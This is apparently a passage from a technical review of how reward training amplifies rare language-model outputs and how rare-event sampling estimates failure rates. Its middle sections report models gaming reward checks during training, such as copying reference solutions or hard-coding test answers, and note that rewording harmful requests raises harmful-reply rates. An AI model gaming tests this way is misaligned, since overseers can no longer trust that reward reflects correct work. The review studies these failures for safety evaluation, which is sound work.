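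### Continuous weights and deeper networks

Isolation depends partly on the weights being discrete. If the weights can take any value and the margin is zero, every point on the line segment between two solutions is also a solution, so the solutions form a single connected region and the puzzle doesn't arise. This argument fails for a negative margin, which lets the perceptron get examples slightly wrong. Gong and colleagues leave open whether stable algorithms can find isolated groups of solutions when the weights are continuous.

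Networks whose weights take several discrete levels look more like the binary case than the continuous one. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extended the replica calculation to these networks. Most solutions were still isolated, but there were also still dense, accessible regions of solutions.

The evidence on deeper networks is mainly experimental. Baldassi and colleagues trained multilayer networks with binary weights on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. With about ten million weights, the networks fitted the training images perfectly and got 1.25% of new images wrong. Random walks from the trained weights again stayed among solutions over long distances. The trained weights classified new images more accurately than the solutions the walks reached later, so the algorithm had found unusually good solutions even within one cluster.

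In networks with continuous weights, training can also select solutions for reasons other than how many others lie nearby. Azizian and colleagues' results, for example, imply that gradient descent can spend most of its time in a shallow valley because the noise there is low. Abbe and colleagues say it would be interesting to find out whether connected webs of solutions matter for neural networks more generally. Their theorems, like those of 2026, cover a single layer of binary weights and random data, which is very different from a language model.

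## What does optimising a reward do to rare outputs?

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with rewards. The model writes replies to prompts, a second model or an automatic check scores them, and training shifts probability towards the replies that score well. This can make a very rare reply common, and in an idealised case one can calculate how much its probability rises.

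### The optimum is a tilt

Developers often also penalise the model for moving far from where it started. Fix a prompt, and let π₀(y) and π(y) be the probabilities that the original model and the trained model give reply y. If r(y) is the reward for that reply, the standard objective is to maximise

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over the trained model's replies and β is the price of each unit of KL divergence. The best possible π is

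π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's replies. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the optimum.

This is exponential tilting from large-deviations theory, with the reward as the score and 1/β in place of k. Dorman and colleagues point out that the usual methods of training on human preferences have the same objective as rare-event sampling. Physicists tilt a model's distribution to study its rare replies, but developers release the tilted model.

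Suppose one reply has a probability of one in a million, and its reward is higher by a than the reward shared by all other replies. Tilting multiplies its odds by exp(a/β). At a = 10β, this factor is about 22,000, and the reply's probability rises to 2.2%. At a = 14β, the factor is 1.2 million, and the probability is 55%. In general, a reply with original probability p becomes more likely than not once a/β exceeds about ln(1/p). This threshold is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million reply and 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion reply, so the second reply needs a reward advantage only 50% larger despite being a thousand times rarer originally.

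A failure rate measured before optimisation therefore doesn't bound the rate afterwards. Limiting the KL divergence helps less than one might expect, because raising the probability of the one-in-a-million reply to 2.2% takes a divergence of only 0.19. With a limit of 1, the probability of such a reply could reach 9.5%, and that of a one-in-a-trillion reply could reach 4.3%.

If the reward is known, the new rate is calculable in principle. For any set A of replies, such as all harmful ones, the probability after tilting is

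P₀(A) × (average of exp(r/β) over the original model's replies in A) / Z.

Rare replies can dominate Z, just as rare instances dominate an annealed average. In the 14β example, 100,000 samples from the original model have a 90% chance of missing the rare reply. If they miss it, someone relying on them would predict that the tilted model gives that reply with probability zero instead of 55%. Sampling directly from the tilted model is no easier, because, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains, even choosing the next token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation.

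### Picking the best of n

A developer can also optimise without any training, by drawing n replies from the original model and keeping the one with the highest reward. A reply with probability p and the top reward wins whenever it appears, so its new probability is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p equal to one in a million, this reaches 2.2% at about 22,000 samples and 50% at about 693,000.

Best-of-n selection can raise a reply's probability at most n-fold, because a reply can't be selected unless it appears among the n samples. A developer who picks the best of 16 can therefore bound the failure rate after selection by multiplying the known rate before selection by 16. The corresponding limit for tilting is exp(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. If R is 20β, the limit is a factor of about 485 million.

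For long replies, the two methods nearly agree, in the sense that the KL divergence between their distributions, divided by the number of tokens m, goes to zero as m grows. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this for a simplified model that draws each token independently, with n growing as exp(mδ) and the tilt limited to a KL divergence of mδ. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on earlier ones. Rare replies could still have very different probabilities under the two methods. The 2024 paper only conjectures that they agree in the tails.

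### When the reward is a proxy

Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong:

| Reply | Original probability | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

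The proxy ranks the two common replies correctly, so it looks reliable in ordinary testing. The original model's replies have an average acceptability of 0.74. Picking the best of four raises this to 0.84, mostly by replacing mediocre replies with good ones. Picking the best of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because the hack is chosen 87% of the time. Tilting produces the same rise and fall, but the hack's small lead of 0.02 matters less because tilting takes the size of the lead into account, while best-of-n uses only the ranking. Under tilting, average acceptability peaks at 0.86 when β is about 0.035, and the hack becomes more likely than the good reply only when β falls below about 0.006.

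Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern carefully in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

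d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. They chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty acted like stopping the training early. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted their reinforcement-learning formula to results from methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics problems also rose and then fell as n grew.

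The initial rise has a simple explanation if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of K = σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a second limit that depends on the proxy's training data. If the proxy learned from M comparisons between replies, and each reply is relevant to a new prompt with probability p, the true gain can't exceed

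σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, this limit equals the first one at a KL divergence of about 8.7. Optimising further can't raise the upper limit on the true reward, but it can still exploit the proxy's errors.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of ln M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root. The experiments measured average gains from 8,192 replies per prompt, which is too few to show what happens to a one-in-a-million reply. The proof also assumes that true rewards have normal tails.

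### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens without that assumption. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a reply and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

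If V and X are independent and their tails are light enough for Z to be finite, optimising the proxy reward also raises V. Since exp((V + X)/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), the tilt acts on each part separately, and V rises exactly as it would without the error X. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as β goes to zero. However, much of the gain in proxy reward can be error. If V and X are both normal and X has three times the standard deviation of V, 90% of the gain is error.

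If the proxy reward has heavy tails, a model can get a very large average reward while hardly changing. Suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability x⁻³. Rewards above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 1,000 adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence would add at most 0.2. With a threshold of a million and a new probability of one in 100,000, the average reward also rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. The model would then behave as before in 99,999 out of 100,000 replies, so if V has light tails, the average of V would barely change.

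Kwa and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any heavy-tailed reward, however high the target and however small the allowed KL divergence. In the tilting formula, Z is infinite and there is no optimum at any β. But their theorem doesn't show that training would find one of these models, and they think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow.

They find a similar contrast when a developer keeps only the replies whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average of V among the kept replies returns to its average over all replies as t rises. For example, if V is standard normal and the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³, the error alone exceeds 20 once in 8,000 replies, while V alone does so with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. Almost every reply that scores above 20 therefore does so because of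 a large error, an effect known as the "one big jump" of heavy-tailed sums.

Another of their examples shows that light tails aren't enough without independence. Let V be standard normal. For mediocre replies, those with V between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. All other replies have no error. The proxy is then right on average at every level of quality, yet nearly all the replies that pass a very high threshold are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind explains why the gold score fell in the 2022 experiments.

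They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. When Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 replies from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, the rewards were roughly normally distributed. Tests on random strings of tokens also suggested light tails, though less clearly for Starling. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one had a natural log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model, so it would need a reward advantage of about 1,340β to compete with ordinary replies. Using it in 1% of replies would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

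This is somewhat reassuring about those two models, but the sample was too small to reach far into the tail, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider agents strong enough to bring about outcomes that random behaviour would almost never reach. They prove that unless the proxy contains a vast amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will do worse than one that acts at random. They also show that, with a suitable proxy and a KL penalty of the right strength, an agent needs only a little information about the true reward to beat the best uninformed behaviour. The first result assumes that the values of different outcomes, or of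 different groups of similar outcomes, are independent, so a reward model that generalises well could need much less information.

### Hacks that grow during training

Many developers now use pass-or-fail rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. These rewards are bounded, which rules out the heavy-tailed catastrophe, but training can still make hacks dominant. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which models found ways to copy the reference solution instead of writing their own. They did this in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of coding tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

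On a single fixed prompt, a tilt would stop there, because a hack and a correct solution both earn the full reward. But on a new problem, repeating the hack may be easier than producing another correct solution. If every hack earned a reward, the Maco-RL figures imply that honest attempts succeeded about 19% of the time. If that rate held on new problems, each round of copying the rewarded attempts would multiply the odds of a hack by 5.3, and hacks would go from 12% of attempts to 43% to 80%. A one-in-a-million hack would reach 78% in nine rounds, if it appeared at all. The reward would rise throughout, since it depends only on the total share of accepted answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this case and shows that reward can grow while correctness declines.

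*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports growth of this kind. Only two of eight models learned to hack during reward training without first being fine-tuned in a way that primed them for it. After this priming, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B went from almost no hacking to peaks of 80–90% within 100 training steps, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded when hacks first made up half of a model's attempts across 325 training runs on coding problems. Models with a higher initial hacking rate did not always reach that point sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs. In one setting, the model could see a few of the tests. Honest but wrong programs that passed only those tests were fairly common at first, and programs with hard-coded answers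 were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

They then built a simulator that tracks the log-odds of correct, hacked and other answers on each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would reach the halfway point under eight new training plans. The simulator's typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five actual runs of each plan. They also used it to choose problem orders that delayed the takeover by 97% on average.

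This is good evidence that developers can forecast the growth of a hack once they have seen it. The simulator starts from hacking rates measured before training and replaces any zero with a small positive number. The forecast for a hack that never appeared in those measurements would therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of number.

### What can keep a rare reply rare

Real training doesn't jump to the optimum. If it followed the tilt exactly, after time t it would have multiplied each reply's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r(y)t), so t would play the part of 1/β and stopping early would have the same effect as a larger β. Policy gradient, the usual family of training methods, can be much slower for rare replies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a model in which every reply has its own adjustable score. The score of reply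 y grows at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

The factor π(y) greatly slows the growth of rare replies. Suppose a one-in-a-million reply has a reward 1 higher than all the others. It would become common after about 14 units of time under the exact tilt, but after roughly a million under this equation. Meanwhile, the model may settle on a common reply with a fairly good reward, which raises the average reward and reduces the rare reply's advantage.

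Shang and colleagues also prove, more generally, that training on the proxy gives nearly the same model as training on the true reward for a limited time, if the proxy is wrong only about sufficiently improbable replies. With rewards between −1 and 1 and inputs of unit size, the theorem guarantees that the two models stay within 1% of each other up to time 1 if the misjudged replies have a total probability below 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. Extending the guarantee to time 2 requires a much smaller total, below 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

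These results assume exact averages, but real training uses samples, and some algorithms give a rare success extra weight. GRPO, which Deng and colleagues used, divides each reply's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. If one reply in 16 earns a reward and the rest earn nothing, its scaled advantage is 3.9. For one in 64, it is 7.9. A neural network's replies also share features, so rewarding a common shortcut can make a rarer one more likely. Deng and colleagues include this effect in their simulator, which they use to identify the problems from which hacking is most likely to spread.

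Training can reward only the replies it samples. As *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes, n samples will rarely include a success whose probability is far below 1/n. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews evidence that reward training mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do. In one study that allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem, at most 1% of the problems were solved only by the reward-trained model.

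The same reasoning applies to hacks. Deng and colleagues' runs each sampled about 59,000 replies on average, so a one-in-a-million hack had only about a 6% chance of appearing in a given run if its probability stayed constant. In a run of 10 million replies, it would almost certainly appear. The protection therefore weakens as developers train for longer. A hack that is too rare to appear at first may also become more likely as training changes the model.

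Reward training can also make bad replies rarer, which is often its purpose. In the tilting formula, a reply gains probability only if its reward exceeds β ln Z. That threshold is never below the original model's average reward, so every reply that scores below average becomes less likely. If 1% of the original model's replies are harmful and the reward model scores them 10β below the rest, tilting cuts their total probability to about one in 2 million.

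This works only for harmful replies that the reward model recognises. If it gives an ordinary score to one harmful reply in 1,000, those replies keep their original combined probability of one in 100,000. The total failure rate is then more than 20 times higher than in the first calculation, and the reward model can't detect about 96% of the remaining failures. A developer who used it to check the finished product would miss those failures.

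## How well can sampling measure rare replies to a given prompt?

Reward training can change the rate of a rare reply by many orders of magnitude, so a developer has to measure that rate in the finished model. In the simplest case, the prompt is fixed and only the sampling of the reply is random, so the model and the prompt determine the probability of a harmful reply.

For many prompts, the chance of a harmful reply is small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next token, an automated judge found harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

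Direct sampling estimates the probability of failure by counting failures among ordinary replies. With n replies and a small failure probability p, the estimate's relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so measuring a probability of one in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion replies. Physicists and statisticians have methods for rare events that need less computation, and in 2026 several groups adapted them to language models.

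### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, one draws replies from a second distribution q, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Each failing reply y then counts with a weight that undoes the change:

w(y) = p(y) / q(y),

where p(y) is its probability under the original model. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failing replies, divided by the number of replies drawn. On average this gives the right answer, because a reply that the proposal makes 1,000 times as likely turns up 1,000 times as often and counts for a thousandth as much. The only requirement is that the proposal can produce every failing reply.

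Suppose one reply in a million fails, and the proposal makes every failing reply 100,000 times as likely. One reply in ten now fails, and each failure has a weight of 0.00001. A sample of 100 replies will contain about ten failures, and the resulting estimate of the original failure probability will have a standard error of about 30% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 11 million replies to be as precise.

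Language models suit this method because they compute the probability of each token they produce, so researchers can calculate the weight of any reply exactly. But the weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If two failing replies of 100 tokens differ by 10% in every ratio, their weights differ by a factor of almost 14,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two sources of error. If a fraction r of the proposal's replies fail, the relative variance of an estimate from n replies is

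[(1 − r)/r + D/r] / n,

where D, a chi-squared divergence, measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of the failing replies. In the example, r is 0.1 and D is zero. If D were 99, the same 100 replies would have a standard error of more than 300%. The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does, and has no error at all. Writing it down requires the failure probability, which is the number one is trying to find.

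### Umbrella sampling

Exponential tilting provides a ready-made family of proposals, p(y) exp(kφ(y))/Z(k), where φ(y) is a score that is high for the replies of interest, k is the strength of the tilt and Z(k) is the normalising constant. A single tilt covers only a limited range of scores. Umbrella sampling therefore pools samples from several tilts, and the weight of a reply in the pool is

w(y) = 1 / Σⱼ αⱼ exp(kⱼφ(y)) / Z(kⱼ),

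where αⱼ is the share of the pool that comes from tilt kⱼ. The original model's probability p(y) cancels out, but the constants Z(kⱼ) are unknown.

The constants can be estimated from scores that occur in more than one sample. Suppose replies that score 10 make up 0.1% of an ordinary sample and 30% of a sample with k = 1. The tilt made them 300 times as common, so it must have made replies that score 12 about 300 × e² = 2,200 times as common. If those replies make up 5% of the tilted sample, their probability under the original model is about 0.05/2,200, or one in 44,000, even if the ordinary sample contains none. A stronger tilt that overlaps with this one can extend the estimate further. In practice, one solves for all the constants together to fit all the samples.

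Dorman and colleagues draw samples from a tilted distribution using transition path sampling, which chemists developed to study rare molecular changes. The method starts with an ordinary reply, cuts it at a random token and has the original model write a new ending. With a positive k, the new reply always replaces the old one if it scores at least as high. If it scores lower by Δ, it replaces the old one with probability exp(−kΔ). After enough repetitions, each reply appears in the chain in proportion to its probability under the tilted distribution. The method needs only a model that can continue a partial reply, so outsiders could use it without access to the weights.

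### Children's stories that nobody could read

Dorman and colleagues tried the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that learned to write from simple children's stories. Their main prompt was the opening of a story about a rhinoceros, and every completion had 100 tokens. They studied two scores. One was the log-probability of the completion. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the level of education a text requires:

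4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

On the readability index, a story with four letters per word and ten words per sentence scores 2.4, and a score of 14 corresponds to a university student's reading level. The model is supposed to write for children, so a very high score stands in for unwanted behaviour. The index was capped at 15, partly because chains tended to get stuck on the most extreme completions.

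For each score, Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million completions directly, about 420 million tokens. They then used roughly the same number of tokens on ten tilts in each direction, with 400,000 steps of path sampling per tilt, plus 200,000 direct samples. The direct samples left many parts of the tails empty. The pooled estimate covered those parts and reached densities orders of magnitude lower. For the readability score, it extended well past the highest scores in the training stories. Neither score was close to normally distributed, which Dorman and colleagues attribute to correlations between tokens. This makes extreme values more likely than they would be under a normal distribution.

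The extreme completions scored high without being sophisticated prose. In one of them, a character called Trurururu appears and the syllable "ru" then repeats more than 50 times. The index counts such a string as one very long word. Adding one 120-letter word to a 40-word story can raise its score from 2.4 to 15.9.

These completions also had high probabilities under the model, because it assigned high probability to further repetition, although nothing like it appeared in the training stories. Extrapolating from ordinary completions would have suggested very low probabilities, since those that are harder to read tend to be slightly less probable. As large-deviations theory would predict, the rare event happened in its least unlikely way, which for this model is to repeat one syllable. Dorman and colleagues suggest using repeated tokens as an easily computed warning sign, because software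 can count them while the model is still writing, whereas the index needs complete sentences.

Path sampling can appear to have settled when it hasn't, so they ran several checks:

- They discarded the first 10% of each chain, which still depends on the starting reply.
- They compared parallel chains using the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which is close to 1 when the chains agree, and dropped any tilt with a value of 1.1 or more.
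- They checked that neighbouring tilts overlapped enough to be linked, using a published minimum of 0.03 for the chance that a reply from one would belong to the other.
- They resampled whole chains 100 times to get 96% confidence intervals, which in the tails were much narrower, relative to the estimate, than those from direct sampling.
- They repeated the calculation with only the first half of each run.

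In the half-run check, most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by almost their full value. Dorman and colleagues conclude that those estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude. Some changes were nearly as large as the confidence intervals, so longer chains would help more than extra chains. Strongly tilted chains often got stuck in repetitive text. On four other prompts, the method reached further into the tails than direct sampling in nearly every case, though direct sampling reached further in one tail.

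### Splitting

Splitting changes which partial replies get continued, without changing the model's probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of splitting that physicists introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind.

Suppose a model has started eight replies, each with a weight of 1/8. After a few tokens, seven look harmless and one looks like it might turn toxic. The method gives each group four places. It makes four copies of the suspicious reply, each with a weight of 1/32, and replaces the seven harmless ones with four random picks from them, each with a weight of 7/32. The total weight of each group stays the same. The model then continues all eight replies independently, and the process repeats at the next checkpoint. The estimate is the total weight of the replies that end in failure.

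If a one-in-a-million failure develops in three stages, each with a probability of one in 100, a few hundred replies can be enough to observe every stage. Direct sampling would find the failure only when all three stages happened in one reply.

The estimate is correct on average for any grouping of the replies, but a bad grouping makes it less accurate than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues prove that, for large samples, part of the error depends on how much the true chance of eventual failure varies within each group. The ideal grouping would therefore put partial replies with the same chance together. But nobody knows these chances, and the chance for an empty reply is what the method is meant to estimate.

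### Three methods compared

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing replies from altered copies of the model that are more likely to fail and are partly blended with the original. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but also ones that the original model would be less likely to produce. They therefore test many settings on a tenth of the requests and choose one for each model.

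Yang and colleagues also use altered copies of the model, but train a new one for each event. Their objective resembles reward training with a KL penalty, but replaces the reward with a score that rises as replies get closer to the event. They increase the penalty when the weights become too uneven. Liu and colleagues only split and merge the original model's replies, so they need no altered copy.

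| Method | Models | Smallest probability with an independent check | Saving over direct sampling | Weakness found in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues, April: one altered copy per model | Five chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 | About 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Error grows if the copy differs too much from the original |
| Yang and colleagues, September: one altered copy per event | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | About 10⁻⁹ | Median 5,670 times less computing time for single-token events below 10⁻⁷ | Costs more than direct sampling for common events |
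| Liu and colleagues, October: splitting | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | About 10⁻⁵ | About 2 times fewer samples at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Worse than direct sampling with uninformative groups |

These reductions are not directly comparable, partly because the events have such different probabilities. Yang and colleagues ask how many replies a method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Direct sampling needs about 3/p replies, as in the rule of three, because the main risk is seeing no failures at all. Compared with a method that always needed 1,000 replies, direct sampling would need 30 times as many at a probability of one in 10,000 and 3 million times as many at one in a billion.

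Estimates for rarer events are also harder to check. Angell and colleagues compare their estimates, from 1,000 replies per request, with direct estimates from 10,000. When the true probability is 0.01%, the direct sample has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and they exclude requests where this happens. Among those that remain, the direct estimate is on average 58% too high. The agreement between the two methods is therefore good evidence at a probability of 1%, but much weaker evidence at 0.01%.

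Many of their estimates are far smaller. For one request, they put the probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 at 5 × 10⁻¹², which nobody could confirm by direct sampling. Such an estimate is also a poor guide to nearby prompts. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the estimate for the most successful rewording of this request was 0.0015. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. With 100 tries per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of 100 requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst rewording.

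Yang and colleagues avoided the checking problem by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate another way. In most of their 319 events, a particular token appears in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. The model computes the probability that this token comes next at every step of an ordinary reply, so even replies without the token help to estimate the event's probability. The researchers added up these probabilities over about a million replies and measured an event with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to within 1%.

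For ten such events in GPT-2 with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, in replies of 50 tokens, their method needed about 1,100 replies where direct sampling would have needed 92 million. Training the altered copy used most of the computing time, but direct sampling would still have taken about 950 times as much in total. For more common events, training takes more computing time than it saves. In tests where three words had to appear in order, the method took more computing time than direct sampling at a probability of one in 10,000, and less at one in 33,000.

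The method saved less computing time on harder events. When three words could appear in any order, the altered copy had to cover six orderings, and computing time fell only 11-fold for the rarest of these events, which had a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Single tokens of similar rarity also took about four times as many replies to measure in Gemma-2 as in GPT-2. Perhaps most importantly, the score used to guide the method in these tests was the probability of the target token itself, and such a good guide is rarely available for real failures.

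Yang and colleagues also ran Dorman and colleagues' method on five of the single-token events, with the same score and 1.38 times the computing time. The method gave good estimates at probabilities of 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ but found no examples of the three rarer events, so it estimated their probabilities as zero. Yang and colleagues warn that chains can pass the usual convergence checks and still miss an event entirely. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because they didn't adjust the tilts to each event and sampled only 128,000 replies, compared with roughly 8 million in the TinyStories study.

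Splitting has produced more modest results. Liu and colleagues measured how often TinyStories-33M turned one story toxic, using 14,336 replies per estimate. Their reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million, so it has a standard error of 28%. Over 40 runs with the best grouping they list for this prompt, the average estimate was within 5% of the reference, but individual estimates were typically off by more than the probability itself. Direct sampling would still need about twice as many replies to be as accurate. They also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this prompt, and its estimates varied more than those from direct sampling would have. On Llama-3.1-8B, the splitting results they highlight are for failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, which direct sampling can already measure.

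### The judge and the score

All these methods need a way to recognise a failure. A few lines of code can check for a token or compute a readability index. For harm, researchers use another language model as the judge, and its mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a model fails once in 10 million replies and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000. However good the sampling is, the measured failure rate will be about 100 times too high, because the method estimates how often the judge flags a reply.

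The same problem could affect Angell and colleagues' 10,000-reply experiment. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests, even if the model refused every time. Their results suggest that the judge is more accurate than that, at least for Olmo-3-7B, where it flagged replies to only 17.9% of the requests. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, that would imply a rate of at most about two per 100,000 replies.

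A proposal that favours high-scoring replies can also favour replies that score high only because the judge is wrong, much as reward training exploits a proxy reward. In the TinyStories experiment, for example, repeated syllables had extreme readability scores without being difficult prose. People can read the flagged replies and correct for false alarms, but it is much harder to correct for harmful replies that the judge doesn't flag.

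Most of these methods also need a score that rises gradually towards the failure. If the score is 1 for failure and 0 for everything else, path sampling is just ordinary sampling until it happens to find a failure, because it accepts every new ending. Dorman and colleagues suggest a substitute score that takes many values, such as a count of words that often appear in unsafe text.

The score doesn't have to match the failure exactly. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. A score could reward any attempt to delete data, whether or not the agent has the permissions. The proposal would waste some samples on harmless attempts, but the weights would correct for the change in frequency. A score that is too narrow is worse, because the proposal may then almost never produce some of the real failures.

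Splitting also needs a score that works on unfinished replies. When Liu and colleagues grouped partial stories by the toxicity classifier's score alone, the method needed about 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling, probably because early text gives little indication of how the story will continue. Grouping the stories at random did even worse. The twofold saving came from grouping early text by the model's internal activity and switching to the classifier later.

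### The route that nobody noticed

The most serious danger is a proposal that covers one way of failing but misses another. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 million chance of failing by route A and a 9 in 10 million chance of failing by route B, for a total of one in a million. A developer who knows only about route A draws 5,000 replies from an altered copy that always fails by that route and 5,000 from the original model.

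In the pooled sample, half the replies fail by route A, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁷. This gives an estimate of one in 10 million, which is ten times too low, with a standard error of 1%. The chance that any reply in the sample fails by route B is only 0.45%. If one does, it has a weight of 2, and the estimate rises to 200 times the true value. The method is correct on average because these rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimate, but a developer who runs it once will almost certainly get the underestimate.

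The usual diagnostics don't help here. One of the most common, the effective sample size, falls when a few large weights dominate an estimate. All the failures in this sample have the same weight, so the effective sample size among them is as high as it can be. Yang and colleagues use this measure to control training but stress that it can't show whether the proposal has missed part of the event.

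Relative squared error, like ordinary squared error, can favour an estimate of zero. Such an estimate has a relative squared error of exactly 1, whereas direct sampling with 128 replies has an expected error of about 8 million for a one-in-a-billion event, because a single occurrence in the sample produces an enormous overestimate. Yang and colleagues found a milder case of this problem, in which the event with the worst estimates showed the greatest improvement over direct sampling. They therefore measure errors on a logarithmic scale and treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

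They also deliberately tested what happens when an altered copy of the model misses one route to the event. They trained the copy to produce one word, then used it to estimate the probability that either that word or another would appear. The errors grew as they added alternative words. Liu and colleagues found a larger effect when they broadened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, which made the event 6.6 times as common. Two proposal methods, including Angell and colleagues', had been within 8% of the reference under the original definition, but their estimates from the same samples were about 60% too low under the new one. Splitting was off by 1% to 2% with groups based on the model's internal activity, and by 14% with groups based on the classifier alone.

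Splitting does better here because every continuation still comes from the original model. But it too can miss a route if the early stages look harmless and end up in a large group with few places. Using several proposals based on different ideas about how the model might fail also makes it less likely that they all miss the same route.

Direct samples put only a loose limit on how common an unnoticed route can be. If none of the 5,000 replies from the original model fails, the developer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that all other routes together have a probability below 0.0006. That limit is 6,000 times the estimate for route A. Lowering it to match the estimate would take 6,000 times as many direct samples, and importance sampling was supposed to make such a large sample unnecessary.

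## Can the chance of failure be computed from the network's internals?

Importance sampling and splitting have to produce failures to estimate how often a model fails. This can become impossible when the prompt is random too. For example, a model might fail only if the prompt contains one particular 20-word phrase, which a search is unlikely to find by chance.

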